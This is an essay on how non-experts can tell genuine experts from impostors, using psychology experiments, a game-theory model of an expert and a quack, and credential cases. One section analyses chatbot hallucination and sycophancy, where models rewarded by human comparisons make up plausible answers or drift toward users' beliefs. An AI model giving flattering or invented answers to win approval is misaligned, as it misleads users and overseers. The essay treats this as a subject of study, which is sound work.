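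The self-ratings in the bottom rows of the table are less trustworthy than the results in the top rows. They have the same statistical problems as research on the Dunning–Kruger effect, because the researchers grouped the students by score. The same doubt applies to a later study of medical students by Hodges and colleagues. After watching videotapes of their classmates interviewing patients, the best interviewers raised their self-ratings, which brought them closer to their supervisors' opinions, while the worst didn't change theirs.

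The weak grammar students' failure to revise their estimates of their own scores is also less damning than it looks. They believed they had about 13 answers right, roughly the class average, but actually had about nine. Seeing classmates' tests could teach them that only if they could recognize the correct answers.

Most of this does not apply to the top rows. They compare a student's grades with other people's scores, and use the student's own score only to assign the student to a group. If luck put a few good students in the bottom group, the groups would be more alike and the gap would shrink. The main weakness is the small sample of 36 students, and the gap between the two correlations was only just statistically significant.

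Later experiments tested whether people can recognize someone much better than themselves. Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone called this difficulty the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. In a SmartPlanet interview, Dunning describes the method. Participants took a test of logical reasoning, then saw other students' answer sheets, ranging from terrible to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had right. They could generally spot someone with about four right out of 20, but they thought a student with all 20 right had only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help, so carelessness was probably not the cause.

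Dunning's explanation is that people grade others' answers against their own. Suppose a grader would get 12 of the 20 questions right and marks any answer that differs from his or her own as wrong. The grader will give a perfect paper 12, because it differs on the eight questions he or she got wrong. On a paper with four right answers, the grader will agree with about 2.4 of them. If each question has four wrong options and people's mistakes are scattered evenly among them, the grader will also share about 1.6 of the paper's 16 mistakes, so the paper will get its true score of four.

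If everyone who gets a question wrong picks the same tempting answer, the grader shares about 6.4 of the bad paper's mistakes and marks nearly nine of its answers correct. The gap between the best paper and the worst shrinks from 16 questions to about three. An impostor who makes common errors will therefore look much better than one who makes unusual ones.

Statistical noise could explain some of what Dunning found, since nobody can give a perfect paper more than 20, so any grading error lowers its average. Noise probably can't explain everything, because someone guessing blindly, with an average guess of ten, would overrate the paper with four right answers by six, and participants apparently didn't do that. But Dunning gave these numbers from memory in an interview, without the number of participants, so they deserve less weight than the published grading study.

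Laypeople who know nothing about a field have no answers of their own to compare with an expert's. People with firm but mistaken opinions are the most likely to reject a genuine expert.

Dunning concludes in his 2015 review that organizations also struggle to recognize their most expert members, and that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" misleads them when too few people can see which idea is best. Suppose only 30% of employees can see which of two plans is better, and the rest choose the worse one. One employee picked at random chooses the better plan 30% of the time, but a majority vote among 11 randomly picked employees chooses it about 8% of the time.

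This applies more to the top of the range than to the middle. In the same interview, Dunning says that supervisors' and peers' opinions correlate strongly with the quality of a person's work, far more than the person's own opinion does. He also offers the film *Vertigo* as an example of unrecognized genius, because it flopped on release and much later came first in a British Film Institute poll. This example is weaker than the logic test because films have no answer sheet, so it's hard to say whether the first audiences were wrong or taste changed.

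### When checking is easier than doing

Laypeople can sometimes recognize skill greater than their own, but Wentworth's essay is about cases where this is nearly impossible. In 1774 smallpox killed Louis XV of France, who had a government's wealth and some of the most respected doctors in Europe. In the same year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, infected his wife and children with cowpox, a mild disease that dairy farmers knew protected against smallpox, and they never caught smallpox. Wentworth argues that no reward would have helped the king, because he couldn't have distinguished Jesty from faith healers and quacks. Learning the subject doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because quacks also teach.

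Jesty's claim was fairly easy to check, though. A royal official could have asked a few hundred dairy workers who had had cowpox whether any of them later caught smallpox. But the king had no reason to investigate cowpox before any of the hundred other remedies on offer.

Plenty of problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. Most computer scientists believe that for many problems the gap is enormous. Levy allows that something similar may apply to judging experts, because choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. Wentworth makes the same point about choosing between supposed experts, but he insists in the comments that some answers are as hard to verify as to find.

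One commenter, who lectures on the theory of computation, described a test that works even when the tester can't perceive what the expert is talking about. If you are color-blind and somebody claims that two balls that look identical to you are red and green, you can hide the balls, flip a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you did. Someone who can't tell the balls apart will be right half the time, so the chance of their being right ten times in a row is one in 1,024, and about one in a million for twenty. If you initially gave the claim a one in four chance of being true, ten right answers in a row should make you more than 99% sure it's true.

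The coin matters because people who choose for themselves fall into patterns that a clever impostor could learn. It also matters that the claimant can't see your hands move.

All this shows that an ability exists but doesn't explain it. The claimant may be relying on a scratch or a difference in shine, and may be wrong about the colors. Likewise, a healer who could reliably predict which patients will recover might be judging by their age and general fitness while believing in an energy field. It would be sensible to trust that healer's predictions but foolish to buy the energy treatment.

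The test also assumes that the tester knows what to test. Wentworth thinks the harder part of dealing with experts is deciding what counts as success and which questions to ask, and a method that starts from a clear question skips that part. In the comments, for example, one participant recommended learning about physical security from LockPickingLawyer, who opens commercial locks on YouTube where anyone can see the result. Another objected that the locks may not be a building's weak point, so a visible skill draws attention away from the one that matters. The first replied that a trustworthy opinion about locks is still useful because it leaves more time to check the windows.

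The first participant had used a narrow, visible skill in this way before. This person wanted to learn qigong, a Chinese practice of movement and breathing, but did not know which teachers were good, and so began with a tai chi instructor who had taught a tournament winner. After some slow progress in posture and balance, the student met another teacher in a New York park and recognized at once that he was much better. This is one person's story, and a poor judge could have felt just as certain about a charlatan. But it fits the grammar experiment, in which students who knew more were also better at judging others.

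### Questions for a claimant

A layperson who can't judge an expert's whole argument can still ask, "What should I notice if you're right, and by when?" This turns a claim only experts can judge into one a layperson can check, and it exposes claimants who won't commit to anything. An impostor can get around the question by predicting something that would happen anyway, such as a cold clearing up within two weeks, so it helps to ask what will happen without the treatment too.

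Asking how something works, step by step, can expose a person who has picked up only the vocabulary. Dunning cites experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people claimed to understand helicopters, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then claimed less once they tried to explain them. The question is useful against sincere impostors because they too may be surprised by how little they can explain. But it is unfair to some real experts, who can do a thing without being able to explain it, as Newton's trouble with the dice shows.

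An explanation can be coherent and still wrong. Some schoolchildren work out 33 − 17 as 24 because they always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, and they will make the same mistake every time. Dunning and a colleague went back to the card problems from 1999 and found 36 students who had applied a single rule to all ten. The 28 with the right rule solved every problem and the eight with a wrong rule solved none, yet the two groups thought they had solved 8.9 and 8.3 on average. Asking the same question twice in different words will therefore catch someone who is improvising, but not someone who consistently applies a false system.

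Wentworth suggests putting the same questions to several claimed experts separately, so that they can't coordinate their answers. This too catches people who make up their answers, because those answers are unlikely to match. It won't catch two people who learned the same false theory from the same teacher.

A layperson can also ask a claimant, "What is the best objection to your view?" and then ask a rival whether the answer states the objection fairly. A claimant who hasn't met the serious objections, or who has swapped them for silly ones, may fail this test, but a well-prepared advocate will pass it, for the reasons Levy gives.

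Dunning's research suggests that asking about something that doesn't exist is an unreliable way to expose an impostor. At the end of a college course on psychology and law, he and his colleagues asked students about psycho-legal concepts that the researchers had invented. Of these students, 83% claimed some knowledge of the concepts, many more than in a class that hadn't studied the subject. A little real education evidently made people more willing to claim knowledge of invented concepts, so this kind of trap may catch more half-trained people than complete frauds.

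When two claimants disagree, the best question to ask may be what they both accept. Levy mentions that an outsider can build on this common ground and defer to the rivals about which matters are central. If both engineers agree that sound bolts would have held 30 people, then part of their disagreement is about how many people were on the balcony, which a guest's photograph may settle.

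## A model of an expert and a quack before one judge

A layperson's questions work less well on an impostor who knows what the listener is checking and tailors answers to it. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of how people act when they take one another's choices into account. In their model, a judge hears two speakers, an expert and a "quack" who knows nothing, and must pick one. Each speaker cares only about being picked.

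In an invented example, a curator owns a map drawn between 1400 and 1600, with every date in that range equally likely. Two dealers offer to date it. One can tell the exact date and the other has no idea, but to the curator each is equally likely to be the expert. She can make her own rough guess from the paper and lettering, which is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 25 years, and never by more. Each dealer names a date without hearing the other's, and she hires one of them.

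Hörner and Onuchic call the truth the state and put it on a scale from −1 to 1. Here 1400 is −1, 1500 is 0 and 1600 is 1, so the curator's largest possible error, 25 years, is 0.25.

### The curator's check

The curator can rule out any date more than 25 years from her own guess. Suppose for now that the expert tells the truth, so his date always passes. If the quack's date fails, she knows who the expert is and when the map was made. If both dates pass, her guess can't help her further. A date 20 years from her guess is as likely to be right as one two years from it, because she makes errors of both sizes equally often.

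A date can pass only if the true date is within 50 years of it, and in those cases it passes half the time on average. If the quack names any date from 1450 to 1550, the true date is within 50 years half the time, so he passes one time in four. If he names 1600, the true date can't be later, so he passes only one time in eight. A quack who picks dates at random from the whole range passes 22.9% of the time.

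The curator therefore catches him 77.1% of the time. In the other 22.9% of cases she has an even chance of picking the expert, so she is right about 88.5% of the time overall. This agrees with Hörner and Onuchic's formula, in which the judge picks the expert with probability 1 − *e*/2 + *e*²/6, where *e* is the largest error. When *e* is 0.25, the probability is 0.885.

### Rewarding the less likely answer

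These figures assume that the quack is equally likely to name any date in the range, but he might do better by choosing from fewer dates. If the curator tosses a coin whenever both dates pass, the quack wins 12.5% of the time by naming 1500 and 6.25% of the time by naming 1600. He would therefore name only dates between 1450 and 1550. Economists call this pandering, which means telling listeners what they already find plausible.

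But pandering undermines itself here. Once the curator expects the quack to pander, she knows that a date outside 1450–1550 must come from the expert, so she picks whoever names one. The quack would then do well to name a date outside that range too, such as 1560.

Hörner and Onuchic look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack names each date as often as the expert does. When both dates pass, the curator favors the one further from 1500. This doesn't lower her chance of choosing the expert, because at that point the two dealers are equally likely to be the expert.

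Several tie-breaking rules would work. In the one that Hörner and Onuchic describe most fully, her chance of picking the more extreme date rises from 50% for dates near 1500 to 91.7% for 1600. A quack who names 1600 passes 12.5% of the time and wins 91.7% of those cases, or 11.5% overall. A quack who names 1500 passes 25% of the time but wins only 45.8% of those cases, because the expert's date is nearly always further from the middle. That is also 11.5% overall. Since no date does better than any other, he has no reason to pander. ("Extreme" here only means unlikely to pass the judge's check and has nothing to do with political extremism.)

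The bonus for extreme dates doesn't make it worthwhile for the expert to exaggerate. If the true date is 1500 and he claims 1520, his claim passes only if the curator guessed 1495 or later. Her guess is somewhere between 1475 and 1525, so the lie fails 40% of the time, whereas the true date always passes. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert does best by telling the truth even if the judge would always pick him when both dates failed.

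The game also has worse equilibria, including one in which both dealers name dates at random and the curator picks at random. But none gives her a better chance than the truthful one, and she couldn't improve on it by committing to a rule in advance or staging a longer debate. If the dealers instead speak openly one after the other and her largest error is below 25 years, every truthful equilibrium is worse for her than in the original game, presumably because a quack who speaks second can adjust his date to the expert's. This supports Wentworth's advice to question claimed experts separately.

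The tie-break is the least realistic part of the model. The curator gains nothing in the moment by favoring the less likely date, and finding the right odds takes some mathematics. A real curator might well toss a coin or choose the date closer to her own guess, and either habit would make pandering advantageous again.

### Experts who shade their answers

In earlier models, even genuine experts pander. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a single expert who doesn't know how good their information is. The expert gives an opinion, and the listener later learns the truth and judges how well informed the expert was. The expert cares only about that judgment.

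Suppose 90% of coughs are harmless, and a doctor's examination points to the right answer 70% of the time. Of 100 patients with a cough, ten have something serious, and the examination flags seven of them. It also flags 27 of the 90 harmless cases, so only 7 of the 34 flagged patients are seriously ill. A doctor who only wants to be proved right will therefore call every cough harmless, whatever the examination shows, and the patient learns nothing from the opinion. When there are only two possible answers, such a doctor will honestly report what the examination shows only if the chance of serious illness was between 30% and 70% beforehand.

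Honesty is harder still when there are many possible answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that experts then won't be fully honest except in special cases. In their main examples, experts shift their reports toward what the listener already expects, because a surprising report is likely to look poorly informed. The listener knows this and infers less from every report. In *Professional Advice* (2002), Ottaviani and Sørensen used a related model and found that an expert can credibly send at most two different messages, which convey the direction of the expert's information but not its strength. A dealer in that position could say "before 1500" or "after 1500" and be believed, but not "1590".

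Hörner and Onuchic reach a different result because their judge has to choose one speaker. In the earlier models, the expert's reward is the listener's opinion, so two equally believable speakers would get the same reward, as if the judge had tossed a coin. A judge who has to choose can instead favor the bolder one. Hörner and Onuchic's model therefore suits dealers competing for a job, while the earlier ones suit an expert who wants esteem.

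Real people may not find either set of strategies. *Looking into crystal balls* (Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the one-expert theory in a laboratory. Participants in the expert's role often misreported their information even when honesty could have been an equilibrium, although they were more honest when the truth was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. The people judging them struggled to work out their strategies. Judges who find this hard with one speaker are unlikely to find a finely balanced tie-break with two.

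### Reputation and other complications

Hörner and Onuchic's quack stops pandering only if the two speakers start out equally credible. If the curator thinks the first dealer is 75% likely to be the expert, she does best to hire him whenever his date passes, whatever the second dealer says. If the first dealer is the quack, he can name 1500 and win 25% of the time, more than twice as often as before. If the second dealer is the quack, he never wins. The curator makes fewer mistakes overall, about 6% compared with 11.5%, because the first dealer usually is the expert. But an impostor who already has a good reputation can protect it with safe, unremarkable answers.

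The quack also panders if the true answers cluster in the middle, avoiding the most extreme claims because they are then rarely true. He panders a little if the judge makes small errors more often than large ones. The expert remains truthful in all these versions.

A more restrictive assumption is that exactly one speaker is an expert and the judge knows it. When the curator catches one dealer, she therefore knows the other is genuine. Plato's layperson has no such guarantee. An expert's date always passes her check and a random quack's passes 22.9% of the time, so an expert is about 4.4 times as likely to pass. If only one dealer in four is genuine, a dealer who is judged alone and passes has a 59% chance of being an expert. In an appendix, Hörner and Onuchic study a lone speaker whom the judge can turn down for some alternative. They still find equilibria in which an expert is truthful,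 but a quack sometimes overuses extreme claims, because an extreme claim that passes is stronger evidence of expertise.

They also assume that the quack knows nothing about the subject. Their result about honesty still holds if he has a less accurate version of what the expert knows, but their proof fails if each speaker has separate partial knowledge, as when two doctors have each run a different test.

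The quack must not know the curator's guess either. If she says she thinks the map dates from 1540, he can say 1540 and pass every time. Laypeople should therefore avoid telling a claimed expert what they already suspect. A patient who says "I think it's my thyroid" makes it easier for a quack to give a plausible diagnosis.

The curator's own knowledge also has to be sound. Her guess is rough but never far from the truth. If she had learned a false rule for dating paper, the expert could fail her check, and a quack who had learned the same rule could pass it.

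### An adviser who gives the popular answer

In *‘Identify the Expert’* (2023), Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues created such a situation with 600 people, chosen to match the population of England and Wales by age and sex. Participants answered ten economics questions, each with two possible answers, and after each question saw what two computerized advisers recommended. One adviser, the expert, always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other, the populist, gave the most common answer among 120 laypeople in a pilot study, and was right on four of the ten questions.

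Participants then chose one adviser to answer all ten questions for them. They earned £3.15 if they picked the expert and £1.05 if they picked the populist. They knew that one adviser was always right and the other was right four times out of ten. They also knew how the researchers had chosen the populist's answers, but not which adviser was which. Before the choice, the researchers showed different information to each group of 200 participants.

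| Information before choosing | Chose the expert | Chose the adviser who shared more of the answers shown (ties excluded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answers | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Own answers and own score | 42% | 62.6% |
| Another person's answers and score | 34% | 68% |

All three groups did worse than chance. Most people picked the adviser who agreed with them, as participants in the studies of political agreement also tended to do. In the third group, most even picked the adviser who agreed with a stranger.

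The second and third groups could usually have worked out who the expert was. Since the expert is always right, the number of answers someone shares with the expert must equal that person's score. For example, someone who scored four and shares four answers with one adviser and eight with the other should pick the first. Leaving out ties, only 45.6% of the second group and 38.4% of the third picked the expert.

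The first group, which had no scores to work with, could have made its mistake without reasoning badly. On one question, participants were over 80% confident on average, but fewer than 30% were right. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that a perfectly logical person with each participant's answers and stated confidence would have picked the expert in only 57 of the 200 cases. People who were sure of wrong answers had good reason, given what they believed, to distrust the adviser who contradicted them.

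Participants who knew more economics were much better at picking the expert, just as people who knew more grammar were better at judging others in Kruger and Dunning's study. Among participants with eight or more right answers, 80% to 100% picked the expert, but among those with fewer than six, the share was mostly between 10% and 50%.

Experience helped only a little. In an earlier experiment by the same team, *The expert and the charlatan*, most people chose the adviser who gave popular answers, and explaining his method made hardly any difference. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* reports that almost half still chose him after seeing the correct answer 11 times.

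Alysandratos and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a subject should admit it and choose the adviser they disagree with. This worked in their experiment because popular opinion was wrong on most of the questions and the bad adviser copied it. It would not help people whose own answers are no better than guesses if the quack also guessed at random. The advice is best kept for fields where laypeople are known to share particular mistakes and one adviser seems to be repeating them.

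### Chatbots and news sources

Hörner and Onuchic mainly have AI chatbots in mind. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare two answers to the same question and rewarding the chatbot for the kind of answer they prefer. In the model, the person comparing is the judge. The expert is a chatbot that can look up the answer in a database or with another tool, and the quack is one that can't but can still produce a plausible answer.

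If the truthful equilibrium holds, these comparisons are enough to keep the informed chatbot honest, and every hallucination, or made-up answer, comes from the uninformed one. The made-up answers would be as varied as true ones, but they would drift toward what users already believe, a fault called sycophancy, if the uninformed chatbot had the better reputation or if true answers were mostly unsurprising. Researchers could test this by checking whether a chatbot's errors change when it is presented under a more or less trusted name.

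The difficulty is again the tie-break, because the people comparing answers would have to favor the less expected of two plausible ones. Hörner and Onuchic cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data reward answers that match users' beliefs. Raters therefore seem to favor the more expected answer, in which case the model would predict sycophancy.

In the other application, the speakers are news outlets and the judge is a reader deciding which to trust. This application shows how much the judge's own knowledge helps. The table applies Hörner and Onuchic's formulas to curators whose guesses vary in quality. The "typical error" is the square root of the average variance, and it measures how far off a curator's best estimate of the date tends to be.

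| Largest error in the curator's guess | Learns the exact date for certain | Picks the expert | Typical error before hearing the dealers | Typical error afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 33% | 67% | 41 years | 26 years |
| 50 years | 58% | 79% | 25 years | 12 years |
| 25 years | 77% | 89% | 14 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 90% | 95% | 6 years | 1 year |

Before the dealers speak, none of these curators knows the exact date. After hearing the same two dealers, the best-informed curator knows it for certain 90% of the time and the worst-informed 33% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that plentiful news of uncertain quality can widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed readers in this way, even if no outlet caters to its audience's opinions. The gap in the curators' typical error narrows, however, because the dealers reduce the worst-informed curator's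 by about 15 years and the best-informed one's by only about four.

As evidence, Hörner and Onuchic cite a survey by Angelucci and Prat, who asked people to tell true from false news stories about the same major political events. A person's socioeconomic background mattered up to ten times more than whether the story suited their party. That fits the idea that prior knowledge helps people recognize a reliable source, though background is also linked to other things that could matter, such as how much time people have to follow the news.

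## Credentials, field and interests

The curator in the map example judged two dealers by their answers alone. A real curator would also look up where they trained, what they have published, whether they specialize in old maps, and who pays them. A layperson can check most of this without understanding the dealers' work.

### What a credential certifies

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement among experts. A medical school awards a degree once its examiners judge that a student has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or at least believes, what they consider the basic facts. Someone who trusts the degree is therefore trusting the examiners' judgment.

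A credential is therefore worth no more than the field behind it. Grundmann points out that people successfully taught astrology, alchemy and phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. A diploma in phrenology would have shown that its holder had mastered the subject, even though its claims were false. Goldman cites a more recent criticism by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the scientific evidence for mental health professionals' expertise was weak despite their qualifications.

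Within a sound science, credentials differ a lot in weight. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks the people who might testify on a technical question:

| Level | Who belongs there |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Laypeople |
| 2 | People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science |
| 3 | Scientists with a doctorate in another field |
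| 4 | Scientists from another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician checking the statistics |
| 5 | Scientists with a doctorate in the field |
| 6 | Scientists who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals |
| 7 | Scientists whose findings other experts in the field use in their own research |
| 8 | Leaders of the field, who have advanced its accepted theories or developed its standard methods |

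Anderson thinks a speaker's word should count for more at each level, with the steepest increases at the last three. Citation counts and major grants help identify people at level 7. A Nobel Prize or election to a national academy suggests level 8.

She argues that anyone with a high school education can apply this scale, because biographies and lists of publications are easy to find online. In her test case, the dispute over climate change, she uses only the first few results of a simple web search and the prominent links from them. That limit is reasonable for a famous controversy, where other people have already collected the evidence, but it is harder to keep to for a newly discovered disease or an obscure chemical. The scale also suits only subjects with journals and doctorates. For an electrician, the nearest equivalents are a license and years in the trade.

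Besides rank, Anderson tells laypeople to look for signs of dishonesty, such as faked data, quotations taken out of context or persistent misrepresentation of opponents, and for signs that a person avoids criticism. For example, someone who takes a discovery to the press before showing it to other specialists is avoiding the people best able to find any mistakes in it.

Another warning sign is what she calls dialogic irrationality, or repeating a claim after someone has answered it without replying to the answer. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't responded. But if he had falsely replied that two of the animals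 were reptiles, the same listener could not have told that he was wrong.

### Whether higher status means better answers

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the most respected specialists are also the most accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on questions about the workshop's topic.

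The researchers asked each group five to ten questions whose answers the researchers could check, for instance in unpublished experimental results. Participants estimated each quantity, discussed their estimates with the others and then answered again in private. In the table, a positive figure in the last two columns means that people with higher ratings were closer to the truth.

| Workshop topic | People compared | Rating and years of experience | Rating and accuracy, before discussion | Rating and accuracy, after discussion |
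| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal and plant quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | –0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | –0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.51 | –0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Peers evidently gave high ratings to people with long careers. None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance.

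Their figures don't show that status is useless. Nine of the 12 correlations between status and accuracy are positive, and in groups this small a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant. The average correlation is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the teachers' ratings, the more respected of two participants would have been closer to the truth about 56% of the time. Each person also answered so few questions that luck must have hidden some of the difference in skill.

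Nearly everyone at these workshops had some relevant training, so the study compares better and worse specialists and provides little evidence about how specialists differ from impostors. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. So a layperson can reasonably prefer an ecologist to an accountant on a question about frogs, but has much less reason to care which of two ecologists has published more.

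In two of the workshops, most participants had never met and introduced themselves for only about a minute. The ratings they received still correlated strongly with the ratings they gave themselves (0.68 and 0.85). The strangers were probably all judging the same short résumé, so a participant who had invented an impressive one would presumably have scored well.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar exercise, in which 76 people forecast quantities such as the number of starfish divers would count on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Title, affiliation and age made no clear difference to accuracy, though people who had published were better calibrated. Specialists whom the researchers asked to recommend experts named 85 men and 37 women, and when asked for novices they named 37 men and 31 women. The field may have had more senior men, but a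 recommendation can also reflect who comes to mind.

Studies of formal certificates give mixed results too. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?*, followed newly hired teachers in New York City. On average, having the usual certificate made little difference to students' test scores. Teachers with the same kind of certificate differed much more from one another in their effect on scores, and these differences lasted.

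Sharp, Bashook and colleagues (2002) reviewed 33 findings on whether patients do better with doctors who have a more demanding qualification, the board certification that American doctors earn in a specialty. Certified doctors' patients did better in about half of the findings. There was no difference in most of the rest, and certified doctors' patients did worse in a few. All of the doctors had medical degrees, so this again compares people who had already passed a serious test.

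Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, came closer to comparing doctors with impostors. They trained local people in rural India to act out an illness and sent them to clinics without telling the practitioners. Most of the private practitioners had no medical qualification, but as a group they asked more of the recommended questions and did more of the recommended checks than public clinic staff, and they recommended the correct treatment equally often.

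Medical training still has value. Doctors who worked in both public and private clinics did better work in the private ones, so the public clinics were getting less effort from people who knew more. A qualification shows what someone could once do, but it can't show how much effort they will make on a given day.

### How credentials fail

Credentials also can't show a non-expert which side to believe when both sides have them. Levy notes that physicians and epidemiologists disagreed publicly about who should get an updated Covid-19 booster.

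Peter Duesberg is a harder case for Anderson's scale. He was a celebrated virologist who specialized in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member. He then denied that HIV causes AIDS. He ranks at or near the top of the scale for almost exactly the question he got wrong. Grundmann uses him to show that certificates and awards mainly reflect past expertise.

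Anderson does list the denial that HIV causes AIDS as a crackpot theory that should count against a person, but she uses it as a reason to doubt what they say on other subjects. A layperson trying to settle the AIDS question itself would be reasoning in a circle if they rejected Duesberg because of his view. They can instead doubt him because nearly everyone else at his level disagreed.

Publication counts have a similar problem. Levy points out that scientists cite the colleagues they take seriously and ignore the ones they consider cranks. Mainstream scientists will say the dissenters' work is bad, the dissenters will say a clique is shutting them out, and a layperson looking at the citation counts can't tell which is true. Grundmann adds that controversial papers attract unusually many citations, so a high count may come from critics.

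Dissenters can also build their own institutions. The creationist organization Answers in Genesis publishes a journal with peer reviewers, volumes and abstracts, like any biology journal. Anderson counts publishing in such a venue against an author, but only when the public already knows that the theories involved are baseless. Many readers can apply that test to a creationist journal, but not to a journal with a sober name on a subject they have never heard of.

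Some organizations barely screen their members. In 2004 the British doctor and columnist Ben Goldacre bought a professional membership in the American Association of Nutritional Consultants for his dead cat, Henrietta. A non-expert can judge an unfamiliar credential better by finding out what a person has to do to get it and whether anybody ever fails.

Finally, a person may claim a respectable credential they never earned. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist in Britain for about two decades. She had joined the medical register in the 1990s with a forged degree from the University of Auckland, through a route that exempted Commonwealth graduates from the usual examination. Any employer or patient who checked the register would have found her listed.

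Alemi's fraud came to light because of a criminal case, not her psychiatric work. In 2018 a court convicted her of forging an elderly patient's will, and a local newspaper reporter, Phil Coleman, began looking into her past. He asked the University of Auckland about her medical degree and learned that she had never completed one. The General Medical Council, which keeps the register, then began rechecking about 3,000 doctors who had joined by the same route. In 2023 a second court sentenced Alemi to seven years in prison for the fraud.

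The hospitals that hired her all depended on one check in the 1990s, which had failed, so their decisions were not independent judgments of her credentials. Coleman succeeded because he checked with the university that had supposedly awarded her degree.

Looking someone up on an official register is one of the most useful checks a layperson can make. Suppose that nearly all genuine doctors have a framed diploma and half of impostors print one. A diploma is then only about twice as common among doctors as among impostors. If nearly all genuine doctors are also on the register, but only one impostor in 200 can get onto it, a register entry is about 200 times as common among doctors. Both are supposed to show the same training, but the register entry is stronger evidence because impostors don't control the register.

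### Experts outside their field

A genuine degree can be in the wrong subject. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers, who have expertise in one field but make judgments in another, lack one or both in the second field.

Linus Pauling's vitamin C campaign is an example. In 1976 Pauling and a Scottish surgeon, Ewan Cameron, reported on 100 dying cancer patients to whom Cameron had given large doses of vitamin C. Compared with 1,000 earlier patients in the same hospital's records, the treated patients lived about four times as long. The comparison was weak because a doctor may give a new treatment to patients who are stronger, or at an earlier stage of the disease, than those in the records. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic later randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo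 and found no benefit. Pauling responded by accusing the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

On Anderson's scale, Pauling's Nobel Prize in chemistry puts him at level 8 for chemistry but perhaps only level 3 or 4 for cancer treatment. Knowing how molecules bond doesn't help anyone judge whether two groups of patients were alike to begin with. A layperson could have noticed the mismatch just from the name of the prize.

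The boundary between fields is often hard to see. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from several fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs involves paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and a specialist in any one of these who answers it confidently is probably trespassing on the others. He thinks this is common in academic life. He advises people who realize they are doing it to learn the other field, or else to hold confident opinions only on the parts within their own.

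The usual defense of experts who speak outside their field is that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, a biologist who writes against religion, has said he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion have that scientists lack. Ballantyne takes this defense seriously and examines the experiments on whether skills transfer.

In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some of them had first learned how water bends light and makes things appear out of place. When the researchers moved the target to a new depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. But children in Brazil who could do sums in their heads while selling corn and peanuts on the street failed at similar sums on paper in a classroom. Researchers have generally found that knowledge helps less the more a new setting differs from the one where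 people learned it.

In the most informative study for a layperson, Samuel Wineburg gave high school students and professional historians conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, at the start of the American Revolution. Historians who specialized in America did best, followed by historians of other periods and places, then the students. The middle group knew how to question a witness's motives but lacked some of the background.

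This suggests that an expert from a neighboring field is often worth hearing when no specialist is available, but that a layperson should prefer the specialist when the two disagree. Anderson's scale is roughly consistent with this, since her level 4 is for outsiders with a relevant skill. A statistician at that level may be the best person to ask whether a drug trial was large enough, but no better than other scientists at judging how the drug works. It helps to ask an outside expert which parts of an argument depend on their training.

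Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, predicts that experts will do worse than complete novices on a problem that looks like one from their own field but works differently underneath. Mars argues that the familiar look triggers a confident answer from the expert, while a novice would notice that the problem was strange and slow down. The argument draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. Wineburg's results with historians don't contradict the prediction, since old documents from different countries do call for similar reasoning.

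Mars may explain trespassers' confidence better than Ballantyne does. Ballantyne explains it by the Dunning–Kruger effect, but people who know little about a subject usually express little confidence in their answers. Because Pauling had a theory that had served him well elsewhere, he is more like the people in Dunning's experiment who confidently misapplied a rule about interest.

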